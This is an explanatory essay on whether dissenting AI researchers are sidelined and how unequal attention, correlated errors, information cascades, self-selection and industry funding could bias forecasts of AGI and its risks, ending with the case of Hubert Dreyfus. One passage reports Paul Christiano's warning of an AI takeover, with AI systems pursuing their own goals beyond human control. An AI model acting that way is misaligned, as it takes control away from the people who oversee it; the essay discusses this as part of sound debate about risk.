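# Are dissenting AI researchers sidelined, and does it bias forecasts of AGI and its risks?

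## What it means for a researcher's view to be sidelined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone can build it, how soon, and how dangerous it would be. They also disagree about whose views get a fair hearing. Some say that the money and publicity of AI companies drown out anyone who doubts AGI. Others say that for most of the field's history, talking about AGI or its dangers could damage a scientist's standing. Still others think the doubters were heard and turned out to be wrong. Ministers, investors and newspaper readers mostly cannot judge the technology themselves, so they rely on experts. If some experts get less of a hearing for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, forecasts of AGI and its risks could be inaccurate without anyone noticing.

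### AGI, timelines and risk views

The term AGI dates from 1997. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, it started as a contrast to "expert systems", rule-following programs that worked only in narrow fields, and companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s. The Columbia Journalism Review gives the usual definition, a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute adds that OpenAI used a purely financial threshold, $100 billion in profits, in an agreement with Microsoft. Two researchers who give different dates for AGI may therefore expect the same progress in AI and differ only in how they define the term.

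A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, or some other stated level of ability, will arrive. A risk view is a person's estimate of how likely advanced AI is to do great harm, up to human extinction. Neither estimate determines the other. Someone can expect AGI within three years and think it perfectly manageable, or expect it in fifty years and think it will probably kill everyone.

Most leading AI companies rely on scaling, which means improving AI mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Their main product is the large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT. A sceptic of AGI doubts that it is near or that these methods lead to it, but may still worry a good deal about other harms.

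A dissenter is someone whose view on AGI or its risks is in the minority among the people with most influence at the time, so the same person can be a dissenter on one question or in one group and not in another. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique underlying today's AI. He thinks LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. That makes him a dissenter in Silicon Valley, but his view on timelines is fairly conventional among academics. HEC Paris, a business school, found that some of the most prominent academics at one gathering were unpersuaded by company leaders' predictions of AGI within a few years. On extinction, however, LeCun disagrees with both of his fellow laureates. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that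 he is not worried about it "at all". The majority view also changes over time. When LeCun took up neural networks as a student, most researchers thought the idea hopeless, according to DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching*.

By late 2026, opinions on AI and its risks varied widely. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that an ordinary person, or even a president, could no more stop them than a lone individual could stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development ran at full speed. Hinton, the host, told the same audience that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) was closer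 than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). That month, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticised the extinction forecasts of the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the odds at between one in five and one in three (Pinker 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in *Quillette*). Pinker called such numbers "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). In October, Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the field, had said that the real risks lay elsewhere (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that humanity was already in "the Singularity", the point at which technical progress runs away from human control or understanding. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna criticised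 his statement in detail on their podcast (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 2026, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*).

### The sceptics' complaint

The best-known sceptics are LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Bender. All three say that company money and hype decide who gets funded, hired and quoted, and that people who doubt AGI lose out. But each means something rather different by this "money claim".

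LeCun blames conformity, a "herd effect" that leaves little room for other approaches. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said the labs poach the same engineers from one another and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he calls the result a monoculture. Marcus puts more of the blame on investors. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, he told Hoffmann that "everybody dismissed me" when he argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI. He also said that venture capitalists will pay only for LLMs, with "no oxygen left for anything else". He would like more work on hybrids that join neural networks to older, rule-based AI.

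Bender doubts that AGI is a meaningful goal, so she offers no alternative route to it. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces even the broader term "artificial intelligence" to marketing, saying that McCarthy and his colleagues chose it in 1955 partly to appeal to funders. She and Hanna told KQED that people who promote AI and people who predict doom are flip sides of the same coin. The AI Now Institute argues at more length that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing, and that warnings of extinction do the same by portraying flawed systems as all-powerful. Meanwhile, it says, technologists come to be treated as the experts on medicine or schooling, and nurses and parents have to fight for a say.

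Other complaints concern careers and the press. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* says that sceptics are often kept out of the conversation until a technology's harms are obvious, and that some suffer severe damage to their careers because of their doubts. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan points to the partnerships that AI firms have formed with large news publishers. These deals give publishers a motive to go easy on their partners, but they don't show whether editors act on it.

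LeCun and Marcus are also complaining about the fate of a research programme, which makes it harder to tell whether their views on AGI are being sidelined. An investor who declines to fund an alternative to LLMs may have no opinion on when AGI will come. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that current technology will not lead to true intelligence. But he said in the DT Next article that LLMs are increasingly useful in lucrative work such as coding, while LeCun's newer methods are unproven. That is an ordinary commercial reason to fund LLMs instead.

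### The complaint of those who expect AGI, or fear it

People with short timelines and people who warn of catastrophe start their account much earlier. They say, in what could be called the disrepute claim, that the field long treated AGI and its dangers as a topic no serious scientist discussed, and that parts of the field still see it that way.

People who expect AGI soon complain mainly that educated people refuse to consider the possibility. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how, in 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose warned that nearly everyone was underestimating AGI, and how several other well-known journalists made similar arguments. The complaint is much weaker now that people who expect AGI soon run the largest AI companies. It applies better to the past, and perhaps still to some university departments.

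Those who warn of catastrophe object most to ridicule. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that critics have called the concern fearmongering, a fetish, pseudo-religious and untethered from reality. Researchers in this group also object to what they see as social and professional punishment for raising the subject in good faith. Alexander, who helped write the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people like Alexander were paranoid and should be "laughed out of the room". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied ever calling him names, but stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios and distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. LeCun was less careful about that distinction in his interview with Forlini, where he called effective altruism, a philosophical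 movement much concerned with AI risk, "super toxic" and spoke of its followers' "paranoia".

Some of the hostility toward people who warn about AI may be organised. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying attacks on them. He concedes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

These complaints are hard to judge because researchers who study the harms AI already does, such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, make almost the same ones about people worried about extinction. Bristow and colleagues report their complaints that those people take the funding, have more influence with governments, dismiss their expertise, and are favoured by companies that penalised some of them for speaking up. The two groups cannot both be right about which is sidelined overall, but each could be right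 about particular places, such as a company's research division or a government advisory panel. Bristow and colleagues also consider the division into two camps a caricature. People who agree about extinction may disagree about open-source models, whether intelligence is measurable, or how much choice anyone has over where the technology goes. It is therefore better to look for unequal treatment one stated opinion at a time.

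### The reply that sceptics were heard and lost

Alexander (2026) makes the reply, the lost-argument claim, most plainly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which reviews seven years of exchanges. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted as early as 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, that the models would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they took part in a public debate with Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus had noticed that the models of the day could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander said larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could answer the question, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

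Those predictions about AI's abilities failed, so the sceptics who made them deserve less attention as forecasters than they did in 2022. The failures don't weaken Bender's objection, which is about the meaning of AGI and doesn't depend on what a model will do next. They also don't show how likely a very capable system is to kill people, which is most of what Pinker and Alexander now disagree about.

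The famous sceptics have clearly been heard. Marcus has testified before the US Senate, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun told a standing-room-only audience in April 2026 that LLMs are not the future. But these cases suffer from selection bias, because a researcher whom the field had really silenced would give no interviews about it. The prominence of LeCun and Marcus is therefore poor evidence that lesser-known sceptics do fine, and complaints from people with such large audiences are poor evidence that sceptics in general do badly. The same applies to Christiano and Alexander on the other side.

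### Telling marginalisation from other kinds of defeat

Marginalisation means getting fewer resources, or less of a hearing, than equally qualified colleagues because of one's view. Several common misfortunes resemble it.

In one sense, a researcher's view is sidelined when few others share it. Christiano wants the labs to halt work on better training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He admits that few people agree, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Yet he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, so he holds a formal position despite his dissent on this question. LeCun, another dissenter, has financial backing. His new company reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

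Researchers may also get less attention because their predictions keep failing. That is reasonable, since a field that gave every opinion equal time forever would learn nothing. It is harder to judge cases where colleagues stopped listening before the evidence came in. Even if the view was mistaken, its holders may have been treated worse than they deserved. Other researchers are unpopular for reasons that have little to do with AGI, such as being rude or using a method that nobody has got to work. LeCun has called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "crazy" and "deluded", so if Anthropic's staff don't invite LeCun to speak, the reason may be those remarks rather than his opinion of LLMs.

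A claim that researchers have been sidelined must pass the same three tests whether they are sceptics, expect AGI soon or fear catastrophe.

The comparison test is whether equally qualified people with different views get different treatment. A sceptic's rejected grant application is weak evidence of sidelining if the agency rejects most applications. We also need to know how people with similar records and the opposite opinion fared, and most of the testimony on every side leaves that out.

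The cause test is whether the researcher's view is the reason for the difference in treatment. Good evidence would be reviewers who score the same paper differently when its conclusion changes, or a manager's written reasons for a dismissal. The reasons for a departure are usually less clear. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, interpreted LeCun's exit from Meta as a consequence of disagreeing with the prevailing view, but LeCun's own account at VivaTech included a reorganisation and talk of restricting publications.

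A view's field share is the fraction of researchers who hold it, and its heard share is the fraction of the voices an audience meets that express it. The effect test is whether a difference between the two changes what audiences or forecasters conclude. Suppose 40 per cent of researchers doubted that AGI was near, but only 10 per cent of the experts in the newspapers did. A reader who relied on the newspapers to judge opinion in the field would think doubt was a quarter as common as it was. A forecaster who polled the whole field would avoid that error, unless the researchers had formed their own opinions from the same newspapers.

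## How unequal attention can shift a field's forecast

Two numbers determine how far a view's heard share departs from its field share. Let p be the fraction of researchers who hold the view, and suppose an audience is k times as likely to hear from one of them as from any other researcher. For every 1 − p voices from the rest of the field, the audience then hears kp voices from people who hold the view, so

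heard share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If p is 0.30 and k is 5, the heard share is 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 per cent, so a view held by three researchers in ten looks like the opinion of two thirds of them. If k is 10, a view held by only one in ten accounts for just over half of the voices heard. Anyone who knows both shares can also calculate k. In the earlier newspaper example, the field share is 40 per cent and the heard share is 10 per cent, so k is one sixth.

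The number k combines every reason for the difference. An editor's prejudice would raise it, but so would a good press office, a habit of answering journalists' emails, or a record of correct predictions. A k far from 1 is therefore a reason to look for marginalisation, but not proof of it.

### How the median moves when nobody changes their mind

People often summarise a field's forecasts by the median, the date with half the answers on either side. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 expect AGI in 2032, 400 in 2045 and 300 in 2080. The table shows the forecast an audience would reach if it heard from one group five times as often as from the others and gave each forecast it heard equal weight.

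| Group with five times the attention | Voices for 2032 / 2045 / 2080 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 40% / 30% | 2045 | 2052 |
| 2032 | 68% / 18% / 14% | 2032 | 2041 |
| 2045 | 12% / 77% / 12% | 2045 | 2048 |
| 2080 | 14% / 18% / 68% | 2080 | 2067 |

The same 1,000 opinions can produce a median anywhere from 2032 to 2080, depending on who gets extra attention. If sceptics are being sidelined, as they complain, public forecasts are too early. If people with short timelines are, the forecasts are too late. Extra attention for the 2045 group does not change the median, but it cuts the share of dissenting voices from 60 per cent to 23 and leaves the audience too confident. The same arithmetic applies to views on risk, with probabilities of catastrophe in place of dates.

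The median in this example also moves abruptly. It stays at 2045 until the 2032 group gets more than 7/3 times the attention of the others, then jumps thirteen years to 2032. The mean shifts gradually, and doubling that group's attention brings it forward by about four and a half years. Moderate favouritism may therefore leave a field's median unchanged or shift it a lot, depending on how opinions cluster.

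k can differ from 1 even if nobody is excluded. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists several innocent reasons why early dates get into print more. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers like alarming books. If ten authors write about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest may not. Record-keepers can also favor early dates. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. One database of predictions counted Kurzweil's side as a forecast and left out Kapor's.

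These effects should be weaker in surveys, where people answer because someone asked them. AI Impacts found that the median date in public statements was earlier than in surveys, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate". But one of the reasons it gives for this gap, that people like to say what they think others don't believe, favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

### Fifty forecasters who are worth fewer than two

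Researchers may also adjust their own forecasts to what they hear. An average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one because individual errors partly cancel, but errors that everyone shares remain in the average.

Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

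variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If n forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average forecast has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). When ρ is zero, this is σ²/n. With 50 forecasters and a ρ of 0.6, it is 0.608σ², about the same as for 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding forecasters hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.67 here.

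If a single forecast has a typical error of 15 years, the average of 50 independent forecasts has a typical error of about 2 years. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the average has a typical error of almost 12 years. The group would also look more accurate than it is, since an error that everyone shares doesn't show up as disagreement. Its forecast dates would have a standard deviation of only about nine and a half years, and an analyst who assumed independence would calculate a margin of error of 1.3 years.

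Correlated errors make the average forecast less reliable and can spread a bias from a few influential people to everyone, but they don't by themselves push the forecast earlier or later. High agreement doesn't prove that errors are correlated, because ρ measures the correlation between errors, not opinions, and researchers who have all seen the same good evidence should agree. The value of 0.6 is illustrative. Nobody can measure the true value for AGI before AGI arrives, though shorter-range forecasts might give some idea of it.

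Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, review research on groups to guide AI developers in handling disagreement, for example among the people who label their data. They report that groups with varied backgrounds make fewer correlated errors on complex and uncertain problems, and that people in homogeneous groups tend to keep dissent to themselves. They also argue that a conclusion deserves more confidence, other things equal, when people reach it by different lines of reasoning. On that view, agreement between a neuroscientist and an economist that AGI will arrive in 2035 is better evidence than the same agreement between two engineers from one laboratory.

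Conformity can also make scientists' actions differ from their beliefs. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) models scientists who have beliefs about which of several actions works best but who also prefer, all else being equal, to do what their neighbours do. In such a community, a researcher's decision to work on large language models would be weak evidence of whether she thinks they lead to AGI.

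### How a cascade starts

Sensible people can stop judging independently even when they have no wish to conform. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this happens, in what is now called the theory of information cascades.

Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, state in turn whether AGI will come before 2040. Each has private evidence with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Ana's evidence points to "before", so she says "before". Ben's does too, and he agrees. Chloe's evidence points to "after", but she reasons that Ana and Ben probably each had evidence for "before", which makes two pieces against her one, so she also says "before". Her reasoning is correct, but the others can't learn anything about her evidence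 from her answer, because she would have said "before" either way. Every researcher who answers after her is in the same position.

Suppose researchers give their answers in turn, and each has independent private evidence that is right two times in three. If that evidence exactly offsets what they have heard, they go with their own. The first two speakers will both be right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. If they agree, everyone after them will give the same answer. Otherwise their answers cancel and the process starts again. A long line of researchers will therefore settle on the wrong answer one time in five. Someone who collected the private evidence of a hundred of them would almost never get it wrong.

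Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of this work in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They describe cascades as a complete blockage of learning, but stress that mass behaviour of this kind is fragile. In the example, the unanimous opinion of a thousand researchers rests on what Ana and Ben knew, so one solid public finding could reverse it.

A pure cascade is less likely in AGI forecasting than in the example, because researchers publish arguments and data as well as verdicts. They also give dates, which reveal more than a yes or no. If Ana and Ben say 2031 and Chloe says 2036, she has told everyone something about her evidence. The danger is greater for people who know only the verdicts, such as a minister who learns that "most leading figures" now expect AGI within five years, or a researcher in a neighbouring field who has no time to read the arguments.

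### Who enters the field

Even a perfect poll of AI researchers would leave out people who chose other careers. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, from Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, argues that people's views on timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and optimists about AGI are more likely to work on AGI. Experts will therefore tend to expect AGI sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random would.

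The formula for heard share also applies when a view affects who enters the field. Suppose that 20 per cent of graduates expect AGI within their careers, and that they are two and a half times as likely as the others to go into AI research. They will make up 38 per cent of the field. If journalists then quote them five times as often as their colleagues, the combined factor is 12.5, and they will account for 76 per cent of the voices quoted. Surveying the whole field removes only the factor of five, so their view would still have a 38 per cent share, compared with 20 per cent among graduates.

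AI Impacts drew its evidence from a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher in it expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, and other people outside AI gave later dates than the AI researchers did. Since 2000, the collection had only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from futurists and everyone else.

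The gap could also mean that AGI researchers know more, as AI Impacts concedes, or that they start thinking wishfully after they enter the field. AI Impacts therefore treats the two decades as a probable upper limit on the selection effect. It also notes that sorting people into groups by optimism doesn't bias the overall forecast as long as every group makes predictions at the same rate. But about 80 per cent of the surveys it had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were of AGI researchers.

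It is much less clear whether self-selection makes the field more or less worried about risk. Some people enter AI because they fear it and want to make it safer, while others presumably stay away out of fear. Surveys of the field include only the first group.

### Why a field may need people on the less likely approach

Besides hiding opinions that people already hold, sidelining can stop a field from finding things out. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

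Kitcher's point is that extra workers bring diminishing returns. In one version of his model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability P(1 − e^(−rn)), where P is the method's chance with unlimited effort and r is how quickly it responds to effort. For simplicity, he assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With N workers, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (rN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2r

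Suppose there are 100 chemists, r is 0.1, and the two methods have ultimate chances of success of 60 and 30 per cent. If everyone uses the better method, the community succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The best split puts 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the weaker one, which raises the community's chance of success to 89 per cent. So nearly half the chemists should work on the weaker method, even though everyone correctly believes it is half as promising.

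Chemists who care only about a prize would come close to this without any planning. A crowded method means more rivals for the same prize, so some chemists switch. With these numbers they settle at 68 to 32, and the community's chance of success is still about 89 per cent. But this can fail if a method needs a critical mass before it yields anything. A chemist who switches alone then gains nothing, so everyone may stay put. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head can solve this problem by switching with a whole team. LeCun's new company, with its reported $1 billion, looks like an example.

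The argument supports LeCun and Marcus's call to fund alternatives to LLMs, but not their forecasts. Kitcher's chemists split almost evenly between the methods even though they all agree which is better, and a government could likewise fund a long shot without expecting it to succeed. Neglect still affects forecasts indirectly, because if hardly anyone tries the alternatives, nobody has much evidence about how soon they might work.

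### Can researchers talk to each other too much?

Kitcher asks how to divide a field's effort, while the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked who should see whose results. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between an established method that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, tries the method she currently prefers, and updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. A run of bad luck with the new method can persuade everyone to drop it. Nobody then produces data about it, so the mistake becomes permanent.

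Zollman (2007) found in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* that communities could be more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results. When every scientist shared results with all the others, misleading results reached the whole group at once. When each scientist heard only from two neighbours, the group took longer to agree, but some members kept using the better method long enough to show that it worked.

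The advantage of sparse communication is less robust than it first looked. Zollman had set the two methods' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other values. For ten scientists making 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was also small in a large group. At Zollman's success rates, a fully connected group of 100 got the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparse group always got it right but needed 1,977 rounds. So sparse communication helps only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the methods are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues say, other remedies are better, such as having stubborn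 researchers who keep testing both methods, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone gives up on one.

Later research has also undermined the standard historical example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable, and decades later researchers found that bacteria are the main cause of stomach ulcers. Zollman and others blamed the long delay on the wide influence of Palmer's study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained some form of the word "acid". Researchers had mostly abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement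 example will be easy to find, partly because a widely read mistake has more readers who might spot it.

The weaker claim that a field needs some diversity of approach for a while before it settles still held in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues examined. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the arrangements that keep minority approaches alive can also delay agreement on a correct theory.

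AI as a whole doesn't look much like the narrow case in which Zollman's effect appears. It has thousands of researchers, and it gets a lot of data about LLMs whether or not anyone believes in them. Some parts of the field fit the conditions better. Few people work on alternatives to LLMs, and there is little data about them. There is even less evidence on whether a very capable system would try to seize control, and nobody can gather it by running the experiment many times.

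### How money can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry money can distort a field even if every researcher is incorruptible. Critics of industry funding usually suspect that it changes what researchers say.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard feared that the drugs could be dangerous and counted deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used the quicker measure. These researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, until even researchers without industry money used the measure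 by default. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and started testing more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the same methods both before and after he started taking industry money.

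Holman and Bruner then built the process into Zollman's model. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45 per cent of the time with no treatment, which works 50 per cent of the time. Their methods vary, and some make the drug look better than it is. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Researchers occasionally retire, and each newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. Funding never directly affects anyone's beliefs or choice of treatment to test. Even so, modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the truth, and more funding reduced the likelihood further.

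Researchers in the model start with between 50 and 100 trials a round, and the largest grant adds 100. If a typical researcher starts with 75, the grant raises her total to 175 and makes her about 7/3 times as likely as an unfunded researcher to pass on her methods. If 30 per cent of the community has this funding, the funded group will train about half of the newcomers, and the advantage repeats with each generation.

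An independent funder, such as a public agency, can make things worse if it supports the most productive researchers, because it will favour those whom industry has already made productive. In Holman and Bruner's model, the agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. They admit that it would be hard to persuade people to accept this rule.

This effect requires that researchers use different methods, that the field rewards output, and that a funder can choose whom to support. AI seems to meet all three conditions. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI, so a company could fund researchers who favour the tests on which its models do well, without pressuring anyone. A foundation that fears extinction could produce the same effect without a profit motive, by supporting researchers whose methods tend to find warning signs. Errors about what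 AI can do should be discovered fairly quickly, because customers notice when a product fails, but errors about catastrophic risk could last much longer.

### Dissent that gets in the way

Most of these models treat dissenters as honest people who produce data, but the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that some dissent harms inquiry. Their main example is climate science, where sceptics have forced researchers to keep answering poor objections, and political attacks have made some researchers wary of stating their conclusions firmly. Biddle and Leuschner look at whether dissenting work breaks the field's accepted standards, and whether it protects producers from the consequences of an error while leaving the public to bear the danger. They don't rely on showing bad motives, which are hard to prove and which honest sceptics may not have.

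*On epistemically detrimental dissent* accepts that some dissent is epistemically harmful, and attributes the harm to skewed science and effective publicity for it. It argues that political agendas and severe consequences only make such dissent easier to produce.

Either account would justify giving some dissenters less of a hearing, so a low k isn't always a fault. But both are hard to apply to AGI. Climate science has established methods that a bad paper can violate, whereas AGI forecasts rest largely on judgement, and the field has no comparable standard for a good one. Each side could call the other's dissent harmful. A person worried about extinction can say that sceptics expose the public to danger for the benefit of companies, and a sceptic can say that talk of extinction is skewed science that has been publicised very well. It is safer to call a particular piece of work harmful, such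 as a study that hides its data, than a whole position.

### What data could check

The attention effect is the easiest to test. The test would require surveying a field to find what share of its experts hold a view, then comparing that with the share among similarly qualified experts whom an audience hears from. If the audience has been misled, its guesses about opinion in the field should be closer to the second share than to the first. Researchers are an audience too, and asking them to predict their colleagues' answers can reveal their mistakes, as it did in one survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP).

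Surveys can also be skewed if people with certain views are more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and checked for this bias by comparing response rates across groups. The check is useful but indirect, since it can't show what people who didn't reply think.

If researchers copy one another, anonymous forecasts should vary more than public ones, and forecasts written before a discussion should vary more than those given after it. Forecast dates should also move together when a famous person changes his mind and nothing else has happened. That effect is hard to isolate in AI, where a prominent change of mind often follows the release of a new model that everyone has seen. If the copying has produced a cascade, modest evidence should be enough to overturn it, while a consensus that draws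 on many people's private knowledge should be harder to shift.

If self-selection explains AI researchers' shorter timelines, they should already have expected AGI sooner as students than equally able classmates who chose other careers. Training or wishful thinking would instead produce this difference after they joined the field. Neither comparison shows whose forecasts are more accurate, which depends on how the forecasts turned out.

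Holman and Bruner's mechanism also differs from ordinary corruption in that researchers' conclusions don't change after the grant arrives, as Morganroth's did not. Funders merely select which researchers to support, and the funded group then publishes more and trains more students. A study that looked only for changes of opinion would find none and might wrongly clear the funders.

The claim that a field dropped a good idea too early is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened if researchers had stayed with it longer. But publication dates can rule out some explanations. Radomski and colleagues count the papers that took an idea seriously in the years before the criticism that supposedly ended work on it, a method that would work for neural networks or any other unfashionable approach. If there were hardly any such papers, the criticism did not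 cause the field to drop the idea.

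## Cases from the history of AI before 2015

Historians checked the dates in the story about Palmer and the ulcer bacteria and found that it was wrong. Stories of neglected outsiders in AI need the same checking. One of the earliest is about a sceptic.

### A philosopher at MIT

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of his students also studied with Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory. According to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), they told Dreyfus that AI was about to solve the problems of perception and understanding he was lecturing on, but he didn't believe it. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and according to Brey (2001) this connection led RAND to hire Hubert to evaluate Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's AI programme.

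Newell and Simon worked on symbolic AI, writing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that such programs lack three human abilities: staying vaguely aware of what is at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and thought that programmers could manage without these abilities in two of them. Progress in the other two, he thought, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain.

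Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus, had expected an impartial critic. He delayed Dreyfus's paper before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Simon called the paper "garbage". At MIT, Seymour Papert wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which discussed, among other things, whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. Papert also arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and a computer program, which the program won. Dreyfus later said that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, call the lunch boycott a legend, but Joseph Weizenbaum's recollection supports Dreyfus's account. Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, remembered eating with Dreyfus on purpose because he thought the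 others were behaving childishly.

Dreyfus lost some company in the boycott, but he kept his career and his audience. *The New Yorker* wrote about his paper, he expanded his criticisms into a book in 1972, and he became a professor at Berkeley. He wasn't competing for AI grants, so nobody could deny him one. It is also hard to tell how much his colleagues disliked his opinion and how much they disliked his manner, since he had compared their work to alchemy. In 1985, many of them admitted that he had been partly right but still complained about his hectoring tone.

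By 1985, according to the magazine Science 85, many AI researchers thought that machines able to handle any problem a human can were hundreds of years away. Dreyfus offered to bet that within 20 years the researchers would either be clearly on the right track or have lost interest, and he expected them to lose interest. In 2007 he declared that he had won.

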